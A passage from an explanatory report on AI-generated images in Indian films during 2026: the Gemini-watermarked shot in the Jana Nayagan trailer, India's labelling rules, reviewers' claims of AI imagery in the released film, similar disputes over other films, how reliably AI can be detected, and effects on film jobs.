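The IT ministry's draft rules had no legal force when the trailer was released, so they did not require Google or YouTube to label the shot. The Central Board of Film Certification apparently had no requirement about AI. YouTube's own rule covers "a realistic-looking scene that didn't actually occur", which describes the shot.

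But the same is true of every scene in a fiction film. YouTube said it did not want viewers to think a video was real when it wasn't, and nobody watching a trailer for an action film thinks the man is really about to shoot someone. The producer could also compare the shot to a generated backdrop behind a car, which is an ordinary film effect, but a backdrop is only part of a shot, and here the software made the man and the gun as well. The safer reading is that the producer should have ticked the box. Doing so would have added a line to the description, which few people would have opened, and a single failure to tick it was unlikely to bring a penalty.

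None of the press reports seems to mention whether KVN made this disclosure.

### The same shot under the February rules

If the producer uploaded the trailer today, YouTube would have to ask whether it was synthetic. The answer depends on whether the shot meets the ministry's definition. On the ordinary meaning of the words it probably does, because a computer made the shot and the man in it looks like a real person. The definition covers "any individual", which would include a man who does not exist. *The fine print of perfection* (Bose, 2026) quotes a legal expert who called the definition "intentionally broad" and thought that AI content technically qualifies once nobody can tell it from reality.

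The broad reading, under which the rules cover fiction films, is a little stronger because the definition concerns how material appears and none of the ministry's three exemptions is for fiction. A court could reasonably decide otherwise. A producer might argue that a shot in a fiction film never "appears to be real, authentic or true", because the audience knows the story is invented. The purpose of the rules supports this argument, since the law firm Khaitan & Co describes their aim as curbing deepfakes and misinformation.

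The exemptions are unlikely to help. The one for editing applies only if the edit does not materially change the original, and a wholly generated shot has no original. It might cover a filmed shot that was merely cleaned up in Gemini. The exemption for drafts concerns documents, presentations and similar material. It could protect an AI storyboard in a pitch to investors, but probably not the same picture in a public trailer, even as a placeholder.

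The actual *Jana Nayagan* shot is harder to classify because it may have shown only a pair of hands, and it is doubtful whether hands alone depict an individual. But the rules also cover realistic depictions of events, and loading a gun is arguably an event.

The rules also set no threshold for how much AI makes a video synthetic. YouTube could treat only the one-second shot as synthetic and label that, or treat the whole trailer as synthetic. Under the April proposal, the second approach might require the label to stay on screen for the whole trailer instead of one second.

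The rules also require AI companies to block synthetic material that "relates to the preparation, development or procurement of explosive material, arms or ammunition". Read literally, this could include the trailer's image of a man loading a shotgun, in which case Gemini should have refused to make it. The clause is almost certainly aimed at material such as instructions for making weapons, since the literal reading would stop film-makers from generating most action scenes. But the ministry did not write that limit into the text.

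If the man had Vijay's face, the producer would also have to consider the ban on synthetic material that misrepresents a real person's actions in a way likely to deceive. An actor playing a part in an advertised film would not normally deceive anyone, so this ban should not apply.

The producer probably would not breach the rules by hiding the star. The ban on removing labels applies to intermediaries, so it would not stop an editor from cropping the picture in ordinary editing software. The ban could cause problems for YouTube if the producer used YouTube's own blurring tool.

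### Whether fiction needs a label

Prasada justified labels by saying they help users recognise synthetic material and so prevent deception. This argument is strong for news but weaker for fiction, where viewers already know the events are invented. Viewers may still care how the film-makers produced the images, perhaps because they paid to see the star perform or want film crews to keep their jobs.

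People also share clips without their titles. Vijay was a few months from a state election when the trailer appeared, and a realistic AI shot of him with a gun could have circulated as if it were real. A label within the picture would help with that, but not with ordinary footage of him with a gun, which could mislead people in the same way.

One argument against labels is that it is hard to justify requiring one for a generated explosion but not for a simulated one. The ministry's definition avoids that inconsistency by covering both, but then almost every big action film would need a label, and viewers would soon stop noticing it. Honest producers could also lose goodwill by disclosing AI, while a producer who falsely answers "no" on the upload form might avoid the label if the platform's checks miss the shot.

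No Indian film body seems to have taken a public position on AI labels. The government wants film-makers to use AI. In a paper on AI in cinema, its press office, PIB, called AI a "strategic layer" in India's digital growth and also asked how to ensure "responsible deployment".

South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, is a reasonable compromise. It requires labels on deepfakes, but the law firm Bird & Bird notes that in artistic works the label should not interfere with people's enjoyment. A similar rule in India could require a line in a film's credits and in a trailer's description, which would inform the people who care without putting a notice over the picture.

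## AI images in the released film, July 2026

*Jana Nayagan* reached cinemas on 23 July 2026, more than six months after the trailer. At least five reviewers wrote that the film contained AI-generated images, and one of them reported seeing such images from beginning to end. If they are right, the production used AI for more than the trailer shot. The makers do not seem to have confirmed or denied this.

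### Six months of delay

Nothing said in court suggests that AI had any part in the delay. After KVN sued on 6 January, it emerged that the CBFC's chairperson, Prasoon Joshi, had sent the film to a second panel, the revising committee, because of a complaint about how it portrayed religious sentiments and the armed forces. KVN asked how anybody could complain about a film the public had not seen. On 9 January, the day the film was due to open, Justice P. T. Asha ordered the board to issue the UA 16+ certificate. The board appealed at once, and a larger bench of the same court suspended the order. The Supreme Court declined to intervene.

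In February KVN gave up the case and accepted the second panel, but that route was no quicker. The panel cancelled its 9 March screening because a member was ill. On 9 April about five minutes of the film appeared online, and the whole film followed in high definition. The police arrested three main suspects, including a freelance assistant editor. Tamil Nadu voted two weeks later, and Vijay became Chief Minister in May. Some people suspected the film had been leaked to help him win, and Vinoth was still responding to that theory in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Was Jana Nayagan leaked 'deliberately' to help Vijay in Tamil Nadu Assembly* (2026).

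The board cleared the film on 9 July with an adults-only A certificate, stricter than the one its examining committee had recommended in December. According to DT Next, Vinoth told reporters that the board had also ordered 12 cuts and that the team had no time left to fight them. The cuts shortened the film by only about 20 seconds because KVN dealt with some of the objections by muting lines or changing pictures. The reported changes concern religion and politics, including references to Vijay's party, the TVK (Hindustan Times, *TVK references, 'Tamil Nadu CM' in title card*, 2026), and none concerns how an image was made.

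### What critics saw

Simon Abrams, who gave the film no stars out of four at the American review site RogerEbert.com, has the longest list of AI images. He saw them in the linking scenes as well as the big set pieces. They included extras, song backgrounds, "AI-enhanced versions" of the main actors, and a helicopter that Vijay blows up with an AI rocket launcher. In the climax, soldiers fight laser-firing androids and a platoon of robot dogs, and Abrams thought the whole battle looked lifeless.

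The images of atrocities bothered Abrams more. He describes lynching victims, starving African children and the naked, pixelated corpse of a woman thrown from a van, with AI-generated flies around it. A defender of the film could reply that generated pictures spare real victims and that no child had to act the part. Abrams also argues that AI "enables many of the filmmakers' worst ideas". When a picture of a massacre costs almost nothing, a director no longer has to decide whether the scene is worth the money. This is a stronger objection than the complaint that the images look bad, because it would still apply if they looked perfect.

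Bollywood Hungama was much kinder to the film, giving the Hindi version three stars out of five, but it also criticised poor AI-generated scenes set in Swasnia, a fictional African country that the villain has ruined by starting a civil war. Abrams's starving children probably belong to the same part of the film. The two critics had very different opinions of the film, so the fact that both saw AI there is better evidence than either review alone. One would also expect AI in these scenes because the reported filming locations are all in Tamil Nadu, so Africa had to be shown using sets, stock footage or computer-generated images.

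The News Minute's *Jana Nayagan review* describes a scene in which an AI-generated MGR hands the hero a whip to punish a corrupt politician. MGR (M. G. Ramachandran) was a Tamil film star who became Chief Minister and died in 1987. The scene presents Vijay as MGR's heir, but it was so heavy-handed that it only made the reviewer chuckle. The makers had planned some such reference since at least January 2025, when they released a poster of Vijay holding a whip, with a line from a song in one of MGR's films.

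The MGR scene is one of the more convincing examples because nobody could have filmed him for it, though artists could have built him by hand in CGI or reworked old footage. The scene also raises the same question of consent as the Vijayakanth cameo in Vijay's previous film, and none of the reviews mentions permission from MGR's heirs.

Scroll.in wrote that several scenes "appear to have freely used AI software". The Indian Express gave the film one and a half stars and complained of unfinished AI-generated visuals. By 28 July it had also said in a headline that "cheap AI visuals" undermined a ₹500 crore film.

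Six other reviews do not mention AI images: The Week (2026), Onmanorama, Mathew's *'Jana Nayagan' Review*, Variety India's *‘Jana Nayagan’ Review*, The Hollywood Reporter India's *'Jana Nayagan' Movie Review* and Kerala Kaumudi's *Jana Nayagan review* (2026).

| Review | AI images | Effects and finish in general |
|---|---|---|
| Abrams | throughout the film | "chintzy" robot dogs, lifeless battle |
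| The Indian Express | unfinished | poor |
| Scroll.in | apparently in several scenes | tacky |
| The News Minute | MGR | not discussed |
| Bollywood Hungama | poor, in the Swasnia scenes | weak |
| Mathew | not mentioned | "abominable" |
| Variety India | not mentioned | final battle "second to none" |
| Onmanorama | not mentioned | "polished throughout" |
| Kerala Kaumudi | not mentioned | "shoddy title card" |
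| The Week | not mentioned | not discussed |
| The Hollywood Reporter India | not mentioned | not discussed |

Five out of eleven is an unreliable proportion because many other outlets reviewed the film. Critics who didn't mention AI may still have noticed it but thought it mattered less than the film's other problems, and most of these reviews are mainly about the political speeches. The Hollywood Reporter India mentions AI only when discussing the plot, interpreting the villain's robot army as a warning about the future of AI.

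### Judging by eye

The critics judged by what they saw on the screen, and none of them reports a watermark. Such judgments can be unreliable, as the reviews of the final battle, which features robots, show. Abrams called the battle AI-generated, Mathew thought the effects were a disgrace on such a budget but did not say how they were made, and Variety India admired them.

Cheap CGI and generative AI can look alike, particularly in a crowd or a distant background. A critic who has read about the Gemini star may be quick to blame AI for any bad effect. Abrams was unsure about the dancers around Vijay, whom he called "AI-generated/composited". Compositing could mean that a crew filmed real dancers and an artist copied them into the shot. The production reportedly filmed 500 background artists with Vijay for one song in October 2024, so some people who look artificial may be real.

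He does not seem to have had inside information either. His review attributes the film to Vijay's own production company, when KVN made it.

Critics can also miss AI images, which are hard to spot even for people looking for them. A convincing AI background in *Jana Nayagan* would have passed as a set or a location, so no critic would have written about it.

The film almost certainly contains some AI-generated images. Five critics reported seeing them, one in a fairly favourable review, and two of the five apparently saw them in the same part of the story. The production had also used Gemini for its trailer. However, Abrams's list can't serve as an inventory, and nobody outside the production can say how many minutes the images fill or which tools produced them.

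### The makers' interviews

The producer and the director both gave interviews around the release, but the published accounts do not mention AI. Narayana told Ali that the team had shot and "locked" the film well before Vijay entered public life. He denied the rumour that KVN had altered Vijay's role after the election, but said that KVN had made changes, some because the CBFC required them and others as "voluntary modifications and additions". He did not say what these were. KVN separately said that it had altered the film to distinguish it from the leaked copy.

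The day before the release, Vinoth spoke to reporters in Chennai about the cuts, the leak and the choice of a remake, according to DT Next. In PTI's *Vijay's stardom brings sensitive politics to masses* (2026), he said that an earlier political film of his had reached only a "10 per cent club" of people who already understood the subject, and that he needed a star to reach everyone else. In an interview with the Tamil magazine Kumudam (2026), he discussed the remake, the casting, the leak and the difficulty of building 48 huge sets.

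These interviews had all appeared by 24 July, one day after the release. Rotten Tomatoes dates Abrams's review to 27 July, so the interviewers may not have known that critics would attack the AI images. But the Gemini watermark had been public since January and was an obvious thing to ask about. Either the interviewers did not ask about it, or the answers were not published.

The 48 sets make it unlikely that most of the film came from an image generator, but the filmmakers could still have used AI for scenery behind the sets or for images for Swasnia. DT Next's own reviewer thought that the film had mostly been shot in studios and against green screens, which need backgrounds added afterwards.

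A statement from the makers would be useful but would need checking. At the soundtrack launch in December, Vinoth said the film was not a complete or partial remake, according to 123telugu's *“Jana Nayagan Is 100% Thalapathy Vijay Film,” Says H Vinoth* (2025). Seven months later, however, he said it was "50% of *Bhagavanth Kesari*", according to Bollywood Hungama's *H Vinoth reveals Jana Nayagan is ‘50% of Bhagavanth Kesari’* (2026).

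### Whether the trailer shot was an isolated slip

In January, it was reasonable to say that one watermarked shot proved nothing about the film. After the July reviews, it is hard to believe that the shot was the production's only AI image, though leaving the watermark in may still have been an isolated mistake.

Records from two foreign censors make it less likely that KVN added the AI images in the more than six months between the trailer and the release. New Zealand's Classification Office rated a 183-minute version on 5 January, two days after the trailer came out. The British Board of Film Classification classified a version of the same length on 6 and 7 January. Its notes mention people being hanged and shot, and a young woman's body thrown from a moving vehicle. These sound like the scenes that Abrams later described as AI-generated.

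So those scenes were in the film within days of the trailer. The censors did not record how the scenes were made, and KVN could have replaced the images afterwards without changing what happens in them. The running time can't show whether it did, because replacing a two-second shot with another of the same length doesn't change the running time.

Most of the AI images were probably already in the film in January. The CBFC passed an extra 41 seconds on 14 July, less than 0.4 per cent of the 183-minute film, and the critics describe far more AI than that. To add the rest after January, KVN would have had to replace existing shots with AI versions on a large scale. That seems unlikely, because the obvious use of the delay was to replace AI images with better ones.

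This somewhat weakens the explanation that the trailer shot was a forgotten placeholder, because a team that accepts AI images in finished scenes has less reason to regard a Gemini picture as temporary. It doesn't rule the explanation out. The same team could have used AI for both placeholders and finished scenes, and the people who cut the trailer may not have worked on the film's effects.

Comparing the images in the January version with those in the version shown in India could test this. The British release had no cuts, and the British board lists no classification after 7 January, so cinemas there may have shown the January version or something very close to it. The leaked copy also predates the final changes, but it is pirated and was reportedly a reference edit, a working copy that might contain unfinished effects. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

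It is also unknown whether the trailer shot is in the film. None of the reviews mentions the close-up, which 123telugu placed 23 seconds into the trailer, and it could appear in any of the film's many gunfights. The film has been streaming on ZEE5 since 21 August, so subscribers can check. If it contains a filmed version of the close-up, the Gemini picture was probably a placeholder, but if it contains the picture itself, the makers considered it good enough to keep. Little could be concluded from the shot's absence, since trailers often include shots that the film leaves out.

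### Ratings and earnings

Reviewers disagreed widely. IANS's *Jana Nayagan (Movie Review)* (2026) gave the film four and a half stars out of five and called it a parting gift from Vijay to his admirers. On Rotten Tomatoes, 20 per cent of ten critics were positive, compared with 63 per cent of more than 100 verified ticket buyers. Ten critics is a tiny sample, and people who buy tickets for Vijay's last film are likely to be fans. None of the few audience comments shown on the site mentions AI.

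The film earned ₹80.28 crore (about $8.5 million) in India on its first day, Vijay's fourth-best opening. It had earned ₹220 crore worldwide by 29 July and ₹300 crore by 6 August. Estimates of the final total range from ₹311 crore to ₹325 crore ($33 million to $35 million), which puts it among the highest-grossing Tamil films.

Whether the takings covered the film's budget depends on which estimate is right. They slightly exceed the lowest, ₹300 crore, and fall at least ₹175 crore short of the highest. KVN also received less than the full takings, because cinemas and distributors keep a share. But it had passed some of the risk to buyers by selling the cinema rights in advance, reportedly for ₹106.5 crore in Tamil Nadu and ₹78 crore abroad.

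Amazon Prime Video had agreed to pay ₹121 crore for the film's streaming rights but reportedly withdrew on 12 March, citing the delayed certificate. The leak, which some accounts blame for the withdrawal, came four weeks later.

### Why nobody can say what AI cost the film

Estimating how much money the AI images cost the film requires knowing what it would have earned without them. Too much else was different this time to estimate that from Vijay's earlier films, the natural comparison.

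The leak alone makes it impossible to calculate how the AI images affected the film's earnings. Tirupur Subramaniam, a distributor, estimated that the leak could cost the film ₹300 crore to ₹400 crore. Vinoth, the director, told reporters that the pirated copy had more than 10.2 million views but had barely affected bookings, DT Next reported. Both men had an interest in the answer, since Subramaniam faced losses and Vinoth's film was opening the next day. The gap between their estimates is roughly as large as the film's total earnings, so any effect of the AI images would be undetectable.

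The adults-only certificate shut out teenagers, whom the same report described as a massive part of Vijay's following. If they would have bought one ticket in ten, their absence cost the film about ₹35 crore, but nobody has published the real proportion. Other people may have stayed away because they had already seen *Bhagavanth Kesari*, or because the story had been written to launch a politician who was now in office. The News Minute compared the film to a campaign video released several months too late. The election could also have helped the film by giving supporters a victory to celebrate at the cinema.

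The timing suggests that reviews that mentioned AI had limited room to hurt the film's earnings. The film had taken about two thirds of its final total by 29 July, two days after Abrams's review and a day or so after the Indian Express article. This is only a rough guide, because a few critics had mentioned AI earlier and word of mouth travels faster than reviews. It also leaves out anyone the January watermark had already put off.

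## Disputes over AI images in other Indian films, June to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, viewers judged the publicity for other big Indian films by eye, as critics had done when they found AI images in *Jana Nayagan*. They pointed to an odd colour or a generally artificial look, but no watermark seems to have turned up in any of these disputes. The makers mostly gave answers that nobody outside the production could check.

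### A poster and a teaser for NTR Jr

On 29 June the Telugu star NTR Jr and the director Trivikram Srinivas announced their film *God of War* with a poster. Kumar (2026), in *AI Use Is Going Out of Tune*, a Telugu opinion piece for the film site Gulte, complained that the team had relied on AI to convey the theme. Kumar thought this was why the poster had excited the star's fans but few other people. Kumar also wrote that AI had produced roughly the first half of an earlier teaser for *Dragon*, up to the point where the actors appear. NTR Jr is making that film with the director Prashanth Neel.

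Kumar cites no source for either claim and describes no particular fault in the images. Neither team seems to have replied, so both claims remain unproven.

In the article, Kumar admires people with no technical training who do wonderful things with AI, and objects only to careless use by films that cost hundreds of crores. According to Kumar, some fans could not understand the hurry, because *Dragon* was still a year from release and *God of War* might not arrive before 2029. KVN had more reason to hurry with the *Jana Nayagan* trailer, which it put out six days before the film was due for release. But a film announced three years early usually has no footage to show, so an artist has to invent the picture. The *Varanasi* team spent almost a year doing that in CGI.

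### The *Dada* poster

*Dada: The Sourav Ganguly Story* is a biopic of the former Indian cricket captain, due in May 2027. Its star, Rajkummar Rao, released the first poster on 8 July, Ganguly's birthday. The poster recreates Ganguly's shirtless celebration on the Lord's balcony after India beat England in 2002. *Rajkummar Rao Addresses Criticism Over Sourav Ganguly's Dada Poster Being Called AI-Generated* (Fernandes, 2026) reported that several people called the poster AI-generated and others thought it was badly made.

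The headline of Sunrise Radio's *Internet Shreds Rajkummar Rao's First Look As Sourav Ganguly In Dada* (2026) quotes the joke that ChatGPT "would have done a better job". The joke only makes sense if ChatGPT did not make the poster. Some viewers were evidently using AI as a standard for poor work, so not every such comment is a claim about how the poster was made.

Rao responded in October in an interview with Mashable India, which Fernandes quotes. He said the poster's makers had "learnt their lesson" and understood that they should not rush. He did not say whether they had used AI, and an apology for rushing could apply to either a generated image or a hurried composite.

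Vikramaditya Motwane, the director of *Dada*, responded to the "Made-In-AI" *Chiranjeevi Hanuman* in 2025 by asking who needed writers and directors any more. Directors do not always control their posters, but Motwane's view of this one would be interesting.

A poster should be easier to investigate than a shot in a trailer, because it has not been through video compression and the designer normally keeps a working file with the figure, background and lettering on separate layers. Nobody seems to have published that file or the result of a watermark check.

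### *Ramayana*, from teaser to release

The longest dispute concerned *Ramayana*, a two-part Hindi epic directed by Nitesh Tiwari, with Ranbir Kapoor as the god Rama. Its producer, Namit Malhotra, also heads DNEG, a large visual effects company. The Hollywood Reporter India gives the reported budget as between ₹1,900 crore and ₹4,500 crore (about $200 million to $480 million), so a lack of money could not explain the complaints.

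The dispute had started in April, with a teaser in which Rama walks through a crowd throwing flower petals. Viewers noticed that a man's turban seemed to change from blue to purple, NewsX reported, and many took this as proof of AI. Video generators often fail to keep such details consistent from one frame to the next, but ordinary colour grading can produce the same fault. If a colourist adjusts only the blue parts of a picture, the adjustment may stop applying to an object when the light on it changes.

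The man in the turban then introduced himself in a video as the actor Saket Patel. Free Press Journal's *'I'm Not AI'* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had filmed the scene nearly two years earlier with a real crowd on a real set. He joked that by 2026 an image only had to look too good for people to call it fake. The video showed that he was a real person but not what artists had done to the shot after filming, and one person replied that the colour was still unexplained.

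Malhotra first assured people that his team was working to improve the visuals, according to Telangana Today's *‘Ramayana’ makers react to trolling after social media backlash* (2026). In August he complained that the team was spending "years, millions of dollars" on a big-screen experience that people then judged on their phones, as Fernandes (2026) reported in *'Quite Funny...'*. A phone loses the scale of a cinema image, but it also hides fine detail, so some faults would be more obvious in a cinema.

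Kapoor said he found it funny that people who did not know how artists make CGI assumed somebody had used AI, according to Roy Chowdhury's *Ranbir Kapoor Defends ‘Ramayana”s CGI Amid Social Media Backlash*. He said he had watched Tiwari and Malhotra sit through countless calls about the effects, down to the colour of the sky.

By October the complaints were broader. Jha (2026), in *Ramayana's Trailer Exposes VFX Flaws*, reported that the English-dubbed trailer's effects, music and English voices had disappointed some viewers. Yet its makers were happy to discuss their use of Brahma AI, software that altered the actors' mouths to match English dialogue, which the leads had reportedly recorded themselves. Fans called it the "future of global cinema", according to Eastern Eye. DNEG launched Brahma, so the trailer also advertised another part of Malhotra's business.

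The praise for the lip movements and the complaints about the turban may have come from different people. Still, the reaction suggests that some people did not mind AI when it had an obvious use and the public knew about it.

Some of the artificial look may also have been intentional. An essay in The Hollywood Reporter India compared the crowds at the feet of the demon king Ravana in one shot to ants in matchbox cities. The writer called this a "conscious choice" by filmmakers who could have afforded a convincing crowd, and connected it to the influence of video games on Indian effects work. If so, viewers who noticed that the image looked unreal could still have been mistaken about why.

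The most useful evidence is a Hindi article from Amar Ujala, *How Ramayana VFX Made* (2026), published just before the release. It reported that thousands of people had worked on the effects and that one battle scene took six and a half years. If so, work on that scene began around spring 2020, before the public had a useful image generator. The long production time is good publicity for the film, and artists could have started using AI later, but the reported timeline is hard to reconcile with the idea that someone simply generated the battle with AI.

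The argument over *Ramayana*'s effects continued after the film's release in November. Dhar (2026), in *Ramayana's VFX Verdict*, wrote that discussion of the film had been inseparable from the quality of its effects. On 28 November, Amar Ujala reported that some people were still calling the effects AI. Faisal Malik, who plays Ravana's giant brother Kumbhakarna, replied that such critics did not know the difference between AI and CGI, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). As an actor, Malik knows what happened on set but is not well placed to say how artists finished each shot.

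### *Jailer 2* and Arun Kumar's argument

The dispute over *Jailer 2*, a Tamil action film starring Rajinikanth, is the least clear of these cases. Hindustan Times' *National Award-winning VFX expert Arun Kumar says criticism around Ramayana, Jailer 2* (2026) lists it with *Ramayana* and *Dada* among films whose makers were accused of using AI in publicity. It is unclear which images people objected to, and the makers do not seem to have responded.

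At least one fake picture connected with *Jailer 2* was already in circulation. In June AI or Not (2026), a company that sells AI detection, examined an image that appeared to show Rajinikanth on the film's set with a large metal wheel. Its software gave the image a 99 per cent score for AI and identified Google's Nano Banana as the most likely source. The company does not say who made the picture, and there is no reason to blame the studio. But viewers who had seen a few such fakes might well have suspected the official publicity too.

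The accusation did the film little harm, if any. Outlook India (2026) reported that *Jailer 2* was approaching ₹800 crore (about $85 million) worldwide on its seventeenth day, roughly two and a half times what *Jana Nayagan* earned in its whole run.

C. B. Arun Kumar, who has won a National Award for visual effects and is a dean at the design and media college Pearl Academy, told Hindustan Times that the criticism of all three films came from a growing confusion between CGI and AI. The two are easy to confuse because they can share the same faults, such as skin that is too smooth, light that doesn't match the scene, or a crowd in which everybody moves alike. Viewers who would have called an overly smooth face bad CGI ten years ago now recognise the smoothness from pictures they have made with ChatGPT or Gemini, and blame AI.

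Arun Kumar's explanation is most convincing for *Ramayana*, where there is good evidence of years of CGI work and the critics' most famous example turned out to be a real man. It is less convincing for *Dada*, because film posters are normally made from photographs and may contain no CGI. It also doesn't address the complaint that a picture looks bad, which may be fair even if the viewer is wrong about the tool used to make it.

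Accusations of AI use can be correct even though people confuse CGI with AI. *Jana Nayagan* had attracted the same complaint, and the Gemini star in its trailer supported it. A single shot can also combine a filmed actor, a CGI palace and an AI-generated sky, so it may not be simply CGI or AI.

### Fifteen shots in *Mookuthi Amman 2*

The trailer for Sundar C's Tamil film *Mookuthi Amman 2*, which starred Nayanthara as a goddess and was due on 6 November, led some viewers to say that the director had relied on AI instead of conventional CGI. Daily Thanthi's *‘Mookuthi Amman 2’ graphics controversy* (2026) reported his reply on 30 October, in which he denied that the film's graphics were entirely AI. Outlook India and Hindustan Times' *Sundar C slams claims of Nayanthara's Mookuthi Amman 2 being majorly AI* (2026) both reported him as saying that 15 of about 3,000 CGI shots used AI.

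That is 0.5 per cent of the shots. If the number is right, the description "entirely AI" was far from accurate. But the figure comes from a director defending his film a week before it opened, and he does not seem to have identified the shots.

The percentage also depends on what he counted. Effects teams often include small repairs in their totals, such as painting out a wire, which makes the AI share smaller. Editors favour the most spectacular images when cutting a trailer. If five of the 15 AI shots were in a trailer of 100 shots, AI would account for 5 per cent of its shots, ten times the share in the film's effects work. Sundar C also did not say whether a shot that "used" AI was wholly generated or had only a small generated element, such as a patch of cloud.

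Reports differ on the size of his team. Outlook India gives nearly 400 artists, while *A Day Will Come When Films Are Made Without Shooting* (Kumar, 2026) gives around 800 local Tamil technicians working for more than a year. The smaller figure may cover only the CGI artists and the larger everyone involved. Neither figure can mean that everyone worked on the film full time, because even 400 people working for a year would average almost seven weeks of one person's time per shot, including the simplest shots.

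Sundar C was upset that the critics ignored all this work. He also predicted, Kumar reports, that film-makers might one day not need to shoot at all. Actors would give permission for the use of their faces and voices, and AI would create the scenes and locations. So he was arguing that his technicians had made this film and deserved the credit, not that AI has no place in films.

### Suspicion and a tool's own mark

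Sundar C's figures show why AI is so hard to spot by eye when little of it is used. In the picture test described by Chen and colleagues, the median participant was right about 60 per cent of the time. A viewer who was equally accurate with the 3,000 effects shots in *Mookuthi Amman 2*, for AI and CGI alike, would correctly identify nine of the 15 AI shots but would also mistake 1,194 of the other 2,985 for AI. Fewer than one in 100 of the shots the viewer labelled as AI would actually be AI.

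Viewers allege AI use only in the shots that look strangest to them. But those shots may be bad CGI, while a convincing AI image goes unnoticed.

Asking a chatbot whether an image is AI-generated is not much more reliable. After the release of a promotional video for the film *KHxRK*, which reunites Rajinikanth with the actor Kamal Haasan, an X user showed xAI's chatbot Grok a collage of women from a garage scene. Grok replied that the pictures looked AI-generated, citing their realistic detail, consistent lighting and polished style. Images from an expensive shoot with a good lighting crew can have the same qualities. Navare reported in *Rajinikanth-Kamal Haasan-Starrer ‘KHxRK’ Makers Counter A.I. Accusations With BTS Video* that the makers then released footage of the women on set.

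Specialised detectors such as AI or Not are more serious tools, but they also rely on a picture's appearance. A score of 99 per cent is the program's own confidence in its answer. It does not mean that the program is wrong about only one picture in 100, and it does not show how accurate the program is on polished film publicity.

Gemini itself had added the star in the *Jana Nayagan* trailer, so viewers did not have to decide whether the hands looked real, and they had little reason to argue about whether somebody had used Gemini. The later accusations had no such watermark to support them, but the absence of a star did not prove that a film was made without AI.

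### What a studio could publish

The *KHxRK* footage was a good answer because it dealt with the particular complaint. People had doubted that the women in the garage were real, and the makers showed them on set. Studios often film behind the scenes for publicity anyway, so an answer like this need not cost much. Other accusations call for other material:

| Accusation | What the studio could publish | What would still be uncertain |
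|---|---|---|
| A person in the shot is not real | Footage of the actor on set | Whether artists used AI on the shot later |
| AI generated a creature or a city | The CGI model from several angles, with early versions of the shot | Whether AI made the surfaces or the sky |
| AI generated a poster | The original photographs and the layered design file | Whether AI retouched one of the layers |
| AI made most of the film | A list of the AI shots and what the software did in each | Whether the list is complete |

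The CGI model would be particularly persuasive, because artists could turn it around and show the back of a building.

Sundar C could have done the most with the least effort, because he had already counted the shots. He could have shown all 15 in a video about a minute long, with a sentence about each, so that viewers could compare them with the trailer. This would also have tested the critics, who might have discovered that the shots they hated were CGI.

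Studios have reasons not to do this. Publishing a list invites ridicule of every item on it, and any AI shot left out by mistake will look like a lie. The artists may work for an outside company that does not want to show its methods. Footage also cannot prove that an entire film was made without AI. An outside effects supervisor with access to the project files could check a sample of shots, but a producer would probably not pay for that to answer a few posts on X.

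### How far AI had spread by late 2026

Little reliable data shows what share of Indian productions use AI or how many weeks it saves them. Sundar C's 0.5 per cent is one of the few numbers for a conventional film, and he had a reason to keep it low. Companies that sell AI films have the opposite incentive. Collective's target of saving 60 to 70 per cent is what the company has told investors it hopes to achieve, not a measurement from finished films.

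The range of uses is better documented. A March 2026 government paper from PIB describes software that plans scenes before the shoot, helps with schedules and locations, searches databases of actors, cleans up images, corrects colour and helps with dubbing. The government is promoting the technology, so its list shows what film-makers can do with AI more reliably than what most of them do. Audiences can't detect most of these uses, such as scheduling, so a film could use AI throughout production without being accused of it.

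Some producers were still advertising their use of AI. Daily Thanthi (2026) reported in December that *Avira*, directed by Prabhakaran, would open on 25 December as India's first full-length AI film in cinemas. The makers of *Chiranjeevi Hanuman* had made almost the same claim, and *Love You* had already received a certificate as a fully AI-made film. Three productions wanted the title, which suggests that their backers still thought AI could sell tickets, or at least attract press coverage.

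Vijay Subramaniam, whose company made the AI *Mahabharat* series, disputes that such work is effortless. In The Hollywood Reporter India's *Vijay Subramaniam on AI 'Mahabharat'*, he called the work "hardcore engineering, not just prompting". He also believes mid-scale films will face extinction. This forecast warrants caution because he would gain if producers either made huge star vehicles or came to a company like his.

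### Jobs, and who has spoken about them

The effect on jobs is even harder to measure. *Mookuthi Amman 2* and *Ramayana* both employed large effects teams while viewers were calling them AI films, so AI had not replaced effects artists on the biggest productions. It is unclear whether these films would have hired more people without AI, or what happened at small studios that depend on simpler work, such as painting out wires and extending backgrounds, where a generated image is most likely to be good enough. There seem to be no figures for editors either.

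Voice actors may be at greater risk. The Hollywood Reporter India said in a headline that AI is replacing them in India and that no law prevents it. Indian films often appear in several languages, and dubbing actors voice the extra ones. With lip-matching software like Brahma, somebody still has to speak the lines, but stars have more reason to record a second language themselves, as the *Ramayana* leads reportedly did. Combined with the voice cloning that Rahman used for dead singers, the software could let a producer release a star's voice in a language the star does not speak, without hiring a dubbing actor.

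Detailed public positions on these issues from unions or producers' associations are hard to find. The Film Employees Federation of South India can stop a Tamil shoot by calling the crew out on strike, but that threat is weaker against software that effects companies use in their own offices months later. Producers' associations have little reason to raise the subject, because their members would like lower costs and a public promise to protect jobs could be awkward to keep.

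Individuals have been more willing to speak. In July the actor and producer Kamal Haasan warned against excessive use of AI and the environmental damage it causes. His daughter, the actor Shruti Haasan, supported him and said people around us know far more than AI does, according to Maalai Malar's *Kamal Haasan's Warning on AI* (2026). Suhail Nayyar, who acts in *Ramayana*, told Variety India that AI should expand what artists can do and not make them dispensable.

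Few people in the industry would disagree with Nayyar in public. But a producer can use the time that an AI program saves either to improve the film or to hire fewer artists. Without a union agreement, each producer makes that choice alone. An agreement could set terms for it, such as a minimum crew or payment for a cloned voice.
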